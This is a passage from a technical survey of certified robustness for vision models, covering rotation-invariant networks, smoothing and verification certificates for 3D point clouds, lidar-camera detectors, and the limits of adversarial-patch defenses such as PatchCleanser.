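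The collapse is due to the size of the shapes. The test digits have an average norm of 10.67, so a 2-degree rotation moves one of average size by 2 × 10.67 × sin(1°), or about 0.37. The smoothing radius is smaller than that, because the earlier limit of 3.2σ for 10,000 samples is 0.32 at the test's σ of 0.1.

They also derived the best certificate possible using only the invariance and the winning label's probability. It is identical to the simple certificate for shifts and strictly stronger for rotations, but it certified no additional samples in the rotation test.

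This work does not cover images on a pixel grid, but the one-line proof applies to any certificate if the transformations are exact. A network that ignores quarter-turns and has an ℓ2 certificate at radius 1 is also certified for changes within that radius followed by a quarter-turn. However, the whole system must be invariant, including any defense around the network. PatchCleanser's masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A half-turn moves them to 0, 28, 61, 94, 127 and 160, a different set that the certification test never checked. Masks of the same size that start every 32 pixels would also hide every 32-pixel patch, and a quarter-turn would map that set onto itself.

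Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extended the argument to outputs that should turn with the input, such as the forces on the atoms of a molecule. They call a prediction robust if, for every small change from x to x′ and every g in the group,

distance between f(x) and g⁻¹ f(gx′) ≤ δ

The inverse g⁻¹ turns the prediction back before the comparison. If f is equivariant, g⁻¹ f(gx′) equals f(x′), so the condition reduces to ordinary robustness against small changes. An existing certificate then also covers all rotated versions.

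Certificates for force predictions on eight molecules hold when the atoms move by up to 2 femtometres in total. The average guaranteed limit on the change in predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test error. But 2 femtometres is about 1/50,000 of the distance between two bonded atoms, so the certificates cover only minute changes in a molecule's shape.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

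An invariant network can still give wrong answers. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* points out that a network that always outputs zero is perfectly shift-invariant. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, their adaptive network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 44.8%, although it still gave every shifted copy of an image the same label.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) splits the mean squared error of numerical predictions into the squared error of the average prediction over all rotations plus the variance of the predictions around that average. If the true value is 5, a model that predicts 3 in all four orientations has no variance and a squared error of 4. A model that predicts 4, 6, 4 and 6 has a mean squared error of 1, all of it from variance. An invariance certificate shows only that the variance is zero.

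Invariance can cause errors if the transformation changes the correct label. A half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so a network that ignores half-turns has to give both the same label. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates a theorem that sets a minimum error for invariant classifiers. Within each orbit, meaning a set of inputs that the transformations turn into one another, the error rate is at least the share of inputs that do not have the most common label. If 60% of the images in an orbit are sixes and 40% are nines, the classifier gets at least 40% of them wrong.

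Weiler and Cesa measured how invariance affects accuracy on upright digits. A network invariant to 16 rotations and their mirror images had an error of 1.68%, compared with 0.91% for an ordinary network. When they kept the symmetry in the first five layers, where it helps to recognise strokes in any direction, and dropped it in the later ones, the error fell to 0.68%. However, the network was no longer guaranteed to give a rotated digit the same label.

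## Rotated shapes and altered points in 3D point clouds

On a pixel grid, only quarter-turns and mirror flips are exact symmetries. A point cloud has no grid and is just an unordered list of 3D coordinates, usually of points on the surface of an object. Lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses, produce such lists directly. Rotating the shape multiplies every point by the same matrix without blending neighbours, so turning it by 30 degrees and back restores it, apart from rounding.

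PointNet, the network that most certificates in this area use, has to give the same answer whatever the order of the points. It computes features for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points. If three points have the feature pairs (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), the result is (0.7, 0.9) in any order, and deleting the third point does not change it. But a single added point with large features could replace both values.

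Attackers can deform the whole shape by rotating, twisting, shearing or tapering it, which moves every point according to a few parameters. They can also move, add or delete a few individual points, with no limit on distance. The usual count of these edits is the size of the larger cloud minus the number of points the original and altered clouds share. If an attacker deletes 3 of 1,000 points and adds 5, the altered cloud has 1,002 points and shares 997 with the original, so the count is 5.

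### Exact invariance and what breaks it

Rotations preserve distances. The points (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0) are 5 apart, and a 45-degree rotation about the vertical axis moves the second point to about (−0.71, 4.95, 0), still 5 from the first. A network that uses only the distances between points therefore gives the same answer however the shape is rotated, without the bounds or smoothing needed to certify image classifiers against rotation. But a shape and its mirror image have the same distances, so the network can't tell a left shoe from a right one.

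Another design first rotates each shape into a standard position, for example by lining up the directions in which its points spread most with the coordinate axes, and then applies an ordinary network. A direction and its opposite fit equally well, which leaves four possible orientations, and averaging the network's scores over all four removes that ambiguity. A square table top is harder because its points spread equally in every horizontal direction, so moving one point slightly can rotate the chosen directions by a large angle.

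How a network selects points can also break the symmetry. Many networks thin out the cloud by repeatedly picking the point farthest from those already chosen. Each pick depends only on distances, except for the starting point, which is often random or the first in the list. Reordering the list can then change which points are selected and possibly the predicted label.

The standard preparation, which centres each cloud and scales it to fit a sphere of radius 1, helps against shifts and changes of size only if it happens after the attack. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) shifted shapes that were already centred, and the average shift it could certify for PointNet was 0.07. But if the preparation comes after the attack, one added point ten times as far out as the rest shrinks the object to about a tenth of its size.

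### Taylor bounds for rotated points

PointNet works on raw coordinates, so it is not invariant to rotation, and a robustness proof has to cover a range of angles. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduces 3DCertify, a verifier that does this. Like DeepG on images, it bounds each rotated coordinate between two linear functions of the angle. Rotated coordinates vary smoothly with the angle, without the kinks that image interpolation causes, so 3DCertify can compute these bounds with a formula instead of searching for them as DeepG does.

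The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. A turn by θ about the vertical axis moves the first coordinate of a point (x, y, z) to

x cos θ − y sin θ = x − yθ + R, where R = ½(−x cos ξ + y sin ξ) θ²

for some angle ξ between 0 and θ. The line is x − yθ, and interval arithmetic bounds the remainder R. For the point (1, 1, 1) and turns of up to 90 degrees either way, R lies between −2.47 and 1.23, which is useless for an object of this size. For turns of up to 1 degree, R lies between −0.00016 and 0. Since the error shrinks with the square of the angle, 3DCertify splits a wide range into pieces of 2 degrees and certifies each one.

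For combinations of twisting, tapering and rotating, these bounds took about 65 milliseconds, while a 3D version of DeepG took up to 65 seconds and certified the same share of objects.

The maximum in PointNet causes a bigger loss of precision. If one input lies between −1 and 0.25 and another, x₂, between 0 and 1, the older verifier DeepPoly bounds their maximum from above by the constant 1. 3DCertify uses 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which is 0.25 when x₂ is 0. It derives such bounds from the smallest convex region that contains all possible combinations of the inputs and their maximum. The work of computing this region grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum over groups of up to ten inputs and then over the results.

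Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes in 40 classes, with 64 points per shape. Among the objects that PointNet classified correctly, they certified 95.7% for turns of up to 60 degrees about the vertical axis, compared with 54.3% using plain interval bounds. For simultaneous turns of up to 5 degrees about all three axes, they certified 58.7%. Each added axis multiplies the number of pieces needed.

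The method also weakens as clouds grow, because the maximum is taken over more points. For rotations of up to 3 degrees without splitting, it certified 93.5% of objects with 64 points and 37.1% with 1,024. DeepPoly's own bound on the maximum gave 91.3% and 28.1%.

3DCertify can also certify robustness to an attacker who moves every point independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate. It certified no objects for a normally trained network. For a network trained on interval bounds, it certified 91.4% of the correct answers, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. All these networks leave out PointNet's T-Nets, small sub-networks that learn to align the shape, because the verifier can't bound them efficiently.

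### Smoothing over deformations

Randomized smoothing avoids the maximum because it needs only the network's predictions. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) rotates the shape by many random angles about the vertical axis and returns the majority label. The angles of successive rotations about the same axis add, so the certificate has the same form as the one for shifted images, with angle in place of distance. Twists and shears along one axis work the same way.

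Rotations about different axes don't combine by adding their angles. For example, turning by 10 degrees about one axis and then by 10 about another is not a 20-degree turn about the diagonal between them. TPC therefore adds random noise to the coordinates instead, certifies a grid of rotations, and covers the gaps as the image method TSS does. Rotating the cloud further by a small angle moves it by at most that angle, in radians, times the cloud's norm. For 64 points in a sphere of radius 1, the norm is at most 8. If every grid rotation has a certified radius of 0.2, every other rotation must then lie within 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees, of a grid rotation. For 1,024 points the limit is about 0.36 degrees.

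The table compares the two methods on ModelNet40 with 64 points. Misclassified objects count as failures, so the figures for 3DCertify are lower than those above. TPC's certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Permitted change | 3DCertify | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis, up to 60° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Vertical axis, any angle | Not available | 81.3% |
| Three axes, up to 2° each | 61.6% | 81.4% |
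| Three axes, up to 5° each | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Any single axis, up to 15° | Not available | 55.5% |
| Twist up to 20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |

The gap for twists probably overstates TPC's advantage. The 3DCertify figure seems to come from a run that did not split the range, although a twist has only one parameter and splitting would take little computation. Chu and colleagues also trained their networks on each kind of deformation. The results on large clouds are better evidence of TPC's advantage. For turns of up to 3 degrees, TPC's certified accuracy rose from about 83% with few points to 90.5% with 1,024, while 3DCertify's fell to 32.3%.

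3DeformRS also smooths over deformations, and Pérez and colleagues used it to compare four networks on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 scans of real objects. The results depended heavily on training. PointNet's average certified angle about the vertical axis was 2.64 radians on ModelNet40, where it had trained on shapes rotated about that axis, and 0.30 radians on ScanObjectNN, where it had not. Networks trained on twisted shapes also resisted rotations better. None of this training lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

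On a CPU, 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds for each noise level, compared with 13,000 seconds for 3DCertify at 1 degree and 89,000 at 10 degrees. However, in this comparison Pérez and colleagues chose the best of up to 18 noise levels separately for each object, so a single smoothed classifier may not reach the reported accuracy.

3DeformRS also has a problem with more complex deformations. It adds the attacker's parameters to the random ones, which describes an attack on the input only if two successive deformations are equivalent to one with the summed parameters. This is true of rotations about one axis, but not of tapering or rotations about several axes. For those, the certificate does not apply to a system that receives an already deformed shape and deforms it again.

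Smoothing with coordinate noise also protects against small movements of every point. For a total ℓ2 movement of 0.1, TPC certified 70.8% of objects with 64 points and 77.3% with 256. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) claim in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* to be the first to certify against this kind of attack. Their newer method sorts points into 32 overlapping groups by how they fit into the overall structure of the shape, then takes a vote across the groups. They report certificates up to a movement of 0.12, and none beyond 0.02 for ordinary smoothing. But their smoothing baseline uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which obscures most of the shape of an object of radius 1.

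Their proof also has gaps. They argue that small moves leave each point in its old groups, and conclude that no group changes its vote. But the points in a group have still moved, so the network may label the group differently. One step also uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. Until someone repairs these steps, the reported certified accuracy is not a guarantee.

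### Voting over random subsets

Gaussian smoothing is of little use against an attacker who can move a few points anywhere. In ModelNet40's coordinates, one point can move by up to 2√3, or about 3.46. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the certified radius is at most about 1.6, so smoothing can't certify robustness to moving even one point that far. It also needs a fixed number of points, so it can't cover additions or deletions.

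Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, classify thousands of random subsets of the cloud instead, each with only k points, and return the most frequent label. Most small subsets contain none of the altered points. If the cloud has n points and the attacker modifies r of them, the share of subsets with at least one modified point is 1 minus the chance that all k points come from the other n − r. The certificate requires that

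1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n, and p₁ and p₂ bound the shares of subsets that vote for the winner and the runner-up. As with votes over strips of an image, the lead must be more than twice the touched share.

If 30 of 2,048 points are modified, 21% of the 16-point subsets contain a modified point, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points for the certificate to hold. If the winner gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the certificate holds for up to 54 modified points. There are too many subsets to classify them all, so PointGuard estimates the vote shares from 10,000 sampled subsets, and each certificate has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

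On ModelNet40, PointGuard certified 69.7% of the objects against 30 modified points, while an attack with the same budget reduced the undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. Against 50, 100 and 150 deleted points, PointGuard certified 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. DUP-Net, a heuristic defense that removes outliers and fills in missing points, had an accuracy only three to four percentage points higher under a deletion attack, and that accuracy is an upper bound on its robustness.

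### Hashing points into separate groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the chance of error by splitting the cloud into m groups that don't overlap. A hash function turns each point's coordinates, written as text, into a large, random-looking number, and the remainder after dividing by m is the point's group number. A network classifies each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction for the whole cloud.

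The hash assigns each point to a group using only that point's coordinates. Adding or deleting a point therefore changes one group, and modifying a point changes at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. If groups depended on position in the list, one point inserted at the front would move every other point to a new group. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses which groups to change, because the proof assumes the worst choice.

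Let τ be 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for modifications. An attacker who edits t points changes at most τt groups, so by the voting rule for strips the winner's lead must be at least 2τt, or one vote more if the rival wins ties. The largest number of edits that PointCert can certify is therefore

t = (lead − 1 if the rival wins ties) / 2τ, rounded down

For example, suppose 400 groups give 290 votes to "chair", 80 to "stool" and 30 to other classes. Because "stool" wins ties, the lead of 210 counts as 209. PointCert then certifies the answer against 104 added or deleted points, or against 52 modified ones. By modifying 52 points, an attacker can change the votes of 104 groups, which at worst leaves 186 votes for "chair" and 184 for "stool". With 53 modifications, "stool" could win by 186 votes to 184. Zhang and colleagues prove that no larger number can be certified without further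 assumptions about the network.

Each group must have enough points for the network to recognise it. In their tests, each cloud had 10,000 points, split into 400 groups of about 25. They trained the network on such groups, and classifying a whole cloud took about half a second. Using fewer groups raised accuracy when there was no attack, but each altered point could then affect a larger share of the votes.

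### The same number of altered points

Zhang and colleagues report 79% certified accuracy for PointCert and 0% for PointGuard on ModelNet40 with 50 perturbed points. To match the two methods' accuracy without an attack, they used subsets of 256 points for PointGuard. That subset size alone explains the 0%, as the formulas show for 50 modified points out of 10,000.

| Method | Votes the attacker can touch | Lead needed |
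|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, subsets of 16 points | 7.7% | More than 15% |
| PointGuard, subsets of 256 points | 73% | More than 145%, impossible |
| PointCert, 400 groups of about 25 points | Up to 25% | 50% |

With 256-point subsets, PointGuard can't certify any object against more than 26 modified points. With 16-point subsets, it needs a smaller lead than PointCert. Liu and colleagues certified 69.7% with 16-point subsets when the attacker could touch 21% of the votes, so PointGuard would probably certify at least about 70% here, where the attacker can touch only 7.7%. That would put it within roughly ten points of PointCert. The estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues trained on only half the training data and found that, without an attack, PointGuard with very small subsets was much less accurate than PointCert.

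Fixing PointGuard's random selection in advance would not give it the certainty of PointCert's guarantee, because one added point could then affect every subset in the worst case. However, PointGuard held up better in Zhang and colleagues' simulated attacks that deleted thousands of points. Its subsets still contain k points after such an attack, while PointCert's groups are left with too few points to be recognised.

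### Lidar and cameras together

A self-driving car has to locate objects as well as name them, and many systems use detectors that combine lidar with camera images. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies such detectors against an attacker who turns the car in front by up to 30 degrees or moves it from 10 metres away to as far as 15. It adds random noise to the pixels and the points, runs the detector many times, and takes the median of each output number, such as the confidence or the position of the bounding box.

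Their proof uses a grid of angles, as TPC's does. If the image moves by at most Mₓ between neighbouring grid angles and the point cloud by at most Mₚ, with noise levels σₓ and σₚ, the combined shift is

√( Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ² )

If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the shift is 1. The median confidence at any angle between grid points is then at least the 16th percentile of the noisy confidences at some grid angle, since Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The program takes the lowest such percentile over the grid.

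The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the proof succeeded. "Found" means the confidence always stays above 0.8, and "placed" means the predicted box always overlaps the true one by at least half of their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, turned up to 30° | Placed, turned up to 30° | Found, 10–15 m | Placed, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
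| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fusing two sensors helped CLOCs but was not enough for FocalsConv, which always detected the turned car but already placed its boxes wrongly when the car was actually turned by 15 degrees. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence and assume that, within a tiny range of angles, the input changes no more than it does between the two ends of the range. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption only by experiment. The scenes come from a driving simulator, and the images are only 64 by 87 pixels.

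These certificates do not cover an attacker who edits lidar points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested such attacks on two real driving datasets. It split each object's points into an inner and an outer half, and in most cases attacks on either half succeeded about equally often, so a defender cannot rely on protecting only the points along an object's edges.

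### Covering both kinds of attack

Each certificate covers either deformations or edits to a few points.

| Method | Rotations and other deformations | Small moves of every point | A few points moved anywhere, added or deleted | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify | Yes | Yes | No | Exact |
| TPC | Yes | Yes | No | 99.9% |
| 3DeformRS | Yes, if they add up | Yes | No | 99.9% |
| PointGuard | No | No | Yes | 99.99% |
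| PointCert | No | No | Yes | Exact |
| COMMIT | Turned or shifted car | No | No | 95%, with an assumption |

PointCert can't simply be extended to rotations, because a rotation changes the coordinates of nearly every point. The hash then assigns the points to new groups, and all 400 votes may change. Centring or rescaling the cloud before hashing would cause the same problem, since a single added point would change every coordinate.

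PointGuard chooses its subsets without looking at the coordinates, so it could cover both attacks if the network that classifies the subsets were exactly invariant to rotation. Rotating the whole cloud would then rotate every subset without changing its label, so the vote shares would stay the same. A certificate for 30 modified points would also hold if the attacker rotated the altered cloud by any angle about any axis. The network would need to recognise subsets from the distances between their 16 points, and none of the papers discussed here has tested such a network.

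## Attacks that fall outside the certificate

A patch certificate depends on the defender's estimate of the size, shape and number of patches, which attackers don't have to follow. Overestimating these lowers certified accuracy, but if the defender underestimates them, the proof no longer applies.

### The wrong size

For a 32-pixel patch, PatchCleanser uses 64-pixel masks, the first two starting at pixels 0 and 33. Suppose the patch is instead 33 pixels wide and covers columns 32 to 64. The first mask ends at column 63 and the second starts at column 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. No single mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch at about 4% of its possible positions, or a 40-pixel patch at about 34%. Since the attacker chooses the position, one such position voids the guarantee. The classifier may well withstand a visible strip one pixel wide, but the theorem no longer ensures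 that it will.

Xiang and colleagues also tested overestimating the patch size on ImageNet. When they planned for a patch with four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. PatchCleanser's certificate depends only on the masks, so masks sized for a 64-pixel patch give the same 46.1% certified accuracy even if the real patch is smaller.

PatchGuard loses less because its proof can use the difference in size between the window and the patch. A window that covers a small patch also removes some of a rival class's genuine evidence around it. By counting this loss, the proof certifies 87.1% of ImageNette images against 1% patches with a window built for 3% patches, compared with 83.0% otherwise. An oversized window does more harm on low-resolution images. On CIFAR-10, a window for 8 by 8 patches certified 52.8% of images against 2 by 2 patches,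 compared with 63.8% for a window of the right size.

### Long rectangles and second patches

A long, thin rectangle can have the same area as a small square patch and still not fit inside any mask designed for the square. Xiang and colleagues therefore built masks against every rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224 by 224 image, or 501 pixels. Six shapes are enough: 5 by 224, 12 by 83, 23 by 38, 39 by 20, 84 by 12 and 224 by 5. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide (501/6, rounded down), so it fits inside the second shape. Double masking then tests pairs of masks from all six shapes, including pairs with different shapes.

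For K patches, the defense needs every combination of K masks, because one of these combinations hides all the patches. The certificate requires the correct label under every combination of 2K masks. The table gives the certified accuracy for 500 random images per dataset.

| Attack | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
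| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

The attacks in the last two rows cover the same number of pixels, but the two-patch proof requires the classifier to stay correct with more of the image hidden. With 36 masks per patch, PatchCleanser's formulas give masks about 55 pixels wide for a 1% square. Four of these can hide about a quarter of the image, while two masks for a 2% square hide at most 16%.

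The rectangle guarantee covers only rectangles with sides parallel to the image's edges. A strip 100 pixels long and 5 wide, tilted by 45 degrees, has only 500 pixels, but the smallest upright box around it is about 74 by 74. PatchGuard's tests on rectangles are easier to defend against because the defender knows the patch's exact shape. Across eight rectangles and a square, each covering about 4% to 5% of the image, PatchGuard certified between 78.0% and 80.7% of ImageNette images.

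The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of patches. The table gives the number of combinations for 36 masks and the estimated time at 192 images per second, the speed of an undefended ViT-B in the PatchCURE experiments.

| Patches | Combinations in the first round | Combinations to certify one image | Time to certify one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 | 6 minutes |
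| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 | 3.5 hours |

PatchCURE avoids much of this computation by running its early layers only once. Its fastest version with square token groups certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches, compared with 46.8% against one.

*MRCert* reports that neither PatchCURE nor CrossCert's voting defense certifies any 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more. When voting uses 19-pixel strips, each patch touches up to 66 of them, so two patches can control 132 of the 224 votes. The remaining 92 cannot outvote them, even under the tighter count. For PatchCURE with column-shaped groups, each patch can affect at least four of the 14 token columns. The test's four masks can then hide all 14. This arithmetic doesn't rule out certificates for square groups, where part of the image stays visible. PatchCURE's BagNet version failed against two patches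 of any size.

### From the formula to a real sticker

The patch formula, and every proof based on it, assumes that pixels outside the patch keep their exact values. A real sticker can break this assumption even if the attacker does nothing else. It reflects light onto nearby surfaces, and a bright one can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture.

Such changes can be invisible and still fall outside ordinary certificates. One 64 by 64 mask leaves 138,240 colour values visible. If each changes by one brightness step out of 255, the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of √138,240 / 255, or about 1.46. The deterministic ℓ2 certificate described at the start covered only 22.4% of ImageNet images even at the smaller radius of 1. Most classifiers would probably give the same answer after so faint a change, but this is not proven.

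A defender can handle effects that stay near the sticker by planning for a larger patch. Blur spreads the patch by a few pixels, and a raised object casts a shadow beside itself. JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch in a compressed 224 by 224 image can alter a region 40 pixels wide. If the file stores colour at half resolution, as many do, the region can be 48 pixels wide. But if the sticker changes the camera's exposure or colour balance, every pixel changes, and no mask that leaves some of the picture visible can remove the effect.

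A patch also takes up more of the image as a camera approaches it. A sticker 32 pixels wide in one frame is 64 pixels wide at half the distance and 112 pixels wide at two sevenths of it. Over that range, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls by about two thirds. Xiang and colleagues suggest saving time in video by defending only some frames, which leaves the others without a guarantee. As with robot actions, certifying each frame doesn't certify the whole sequence.

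Masking fails if the attacker's pattern covers the object and the object fills the view, because removing the pattern leaves nothing to classify. When Xiang and colleagues configured PatchCleanser for a patch 192 pixels wide, its clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. In one respect, though, the threat model is harsher than reality, since it allows any pixel values inside the patch, while a printed sticker has limited colours and must work in changing light and from several viewing angles.

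### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

If an attacker changes every pixel slightly instead of adding a patch, all 36 of PatchCleanser's masked copies contain altered pixels. If the network inside the defense gives every copy the same wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label after the first round. Any resistance to this attack must therefore come from that network. The main experiments on PatchGuard, PatchCleanser, PatchCURE and MRCert cover only clean and patched images, so they do not measure this resistance.

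Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to rotations and robustness to ℓp changes are largely independent. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), argue that the two conflict, and construct a simple data distribution to prove it. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a noisy number with mean 2/√d or −2/√d, depending on the label. A "rotation" shifts the weak features cyclically.

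The attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d, the limit given in the supplement to *Can we have it all?*. This is tiny when d is large, but it can reverse the average of every weak feature so that they all point to the wrong label. The strong feature hardly moves. A classifier that is accurate on rotated inputs must use the weak features, and the attack turns them against it. Comparing the two situations gives

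accuracy under attack ≤ error rate on rotated inputs × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that makes 2% errors on rotated inputs is right at most 38% of the time under attack.

The published theorem swaps the two accuracies, which makes it much weaker. An attacker can always cancel the weak features, so accuracy under attack never exceeds p. At p = 0.95, the published bound restricts only classifiers whose accuracy under attack is between 94.7% and 95%. In either form, the conflict between the two accuracies comes from relying on many weak features and would disappear if the strong feature were always right.

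Experiments also support a conflict between rotation robustness and ℓ∞ robustness in ordinary networks. Kamath and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images rotated at random within progressively wider ranges. As the range widened, the network kept its label more often when an image was rotated and less often under an ℓ∞ attack. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry showed the same trend. Conversely, training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks made networks less stable under rotation. The rotations were random instead of worst-case, and all the results come from attacks, so they don't directly measure certified accuracy.

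Training first for one kind of robustness and then for the other did not help, because the networks lost the first while learning the second. It worked better to apply adversarial changes to randomly transformed images and gradually make both the changes and the transformations harder. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* found that alternating between the two kinds of robustness during training is critical. Its best jointly trained network did worse than specialised networks in every setting except an ℓ∞ change combined with a rotation and shift.

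Building symmetry into a network seems to help against closely related attacks. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks equivariant to rotations by a fixed set of angles were significantly more robust to small rotations and shifts, and marginally more robust to local distortions.

### What shift invariance can cost

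*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) isolates one cause of the conflict with two images, one of a white dot on grey and one of a black dot on grey. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart when the dots are in the same place. An unrestricted linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each.

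A linear classifier whose output doesn't change under wrap-around shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. If the two classes are a single white pixel and a single black pixel on a gray background, with gray as 0, the sums are 1 and −1. An attacker can bring the white-pixel image's sum to 0 by darkening each of its d pixels by 1/d, an ℓ2 change of only 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 image, this is 0.036, whereas the best linear classifier without the shift constraint would require a change of 1. Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide two-layer convolutional networks with this symmetry behave the same way, and the networks they trained came close to the prediction.

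The MNIST networks differed only in how far they wrapped the image around at its borders. A network without wrapping kept its label under a random shift 18% of the time, and one with full wrapping did so 98% of the time. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet and the vision transformers were less consistent under shifts than ResNets but more robust to attacks. The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence because these networks also differ in many other ways.

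The effect also depends on the data. Singla and colleagues compared convolutional and fully connected networks on two artificial datasets. When each class consisted of 50 random patterns, the average attack needed an ℓ2 change of only 0.033 on the convolutional network, compared with 0.113 on the fully connected one. When the classes consisted of sine and cosine waves, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine already in its class, so shift invariance gives the network no new patterns to separate. Shifted random patterns are new, and they bring the classes closer together.

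### When the label ought to change

A classifier can also be too stable, giving the same answer after a change that alters the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes this failure. Defenses against small changes can make it more common. In an extreme case, an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier certified at that radius on every image would have to give them all the same label.

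The patch problem itself limits what any defense that guarantees the correct label can certify. If two images with different labels differ only inside a region that one patch can cover, each is a patched version of the other, so no system can certify the correct label for both. For example, if the first digit of a speed-limit sign fits under the patch, an attacker can change a 30 to an 80. A system certified on the original sign must still label the altered sign 30, even though every driver would read it as 80. A detector avoids this contradiction because it can issue a warning instead.

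### A patch together with another change

PatchCleanser's argument extends to a patch combined with a small change elsewhere. The defender would need a deterministic ℓ2 certificate of radius r for each of the 666 masked copies of the clean image. Suppose the attacker adds a patch and changes the rest of the image by at most r. Once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is within r of the clean image under the same mask, so it still gets the true label. This also holds if a second mask is added to both images. The rest of the proof is unchanged. With r = 1.46, this would cover the exposure change calculated above. But certified accuracy would be low, because today's deterministic certificates cover few ImageNet images at that radius even without masks.

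To certify a patch on a tilted image, each pair of masks needs a proof that covers the whole range of angles. The masks also have to be slightly larger, because a 32-pixel square turned by up to 10 degrees needs an upright square of about 40 pixels to cover it, including the blending at its edges. The smoothing method TSS takes 1,200 seconds for one ImageNet image, so 666 such proofs would take about nine days. Certified Geometric Training takes one second per image on Tiny ImageNet, so the same number of proofs would take 11 minutes, but only for much smaller images.
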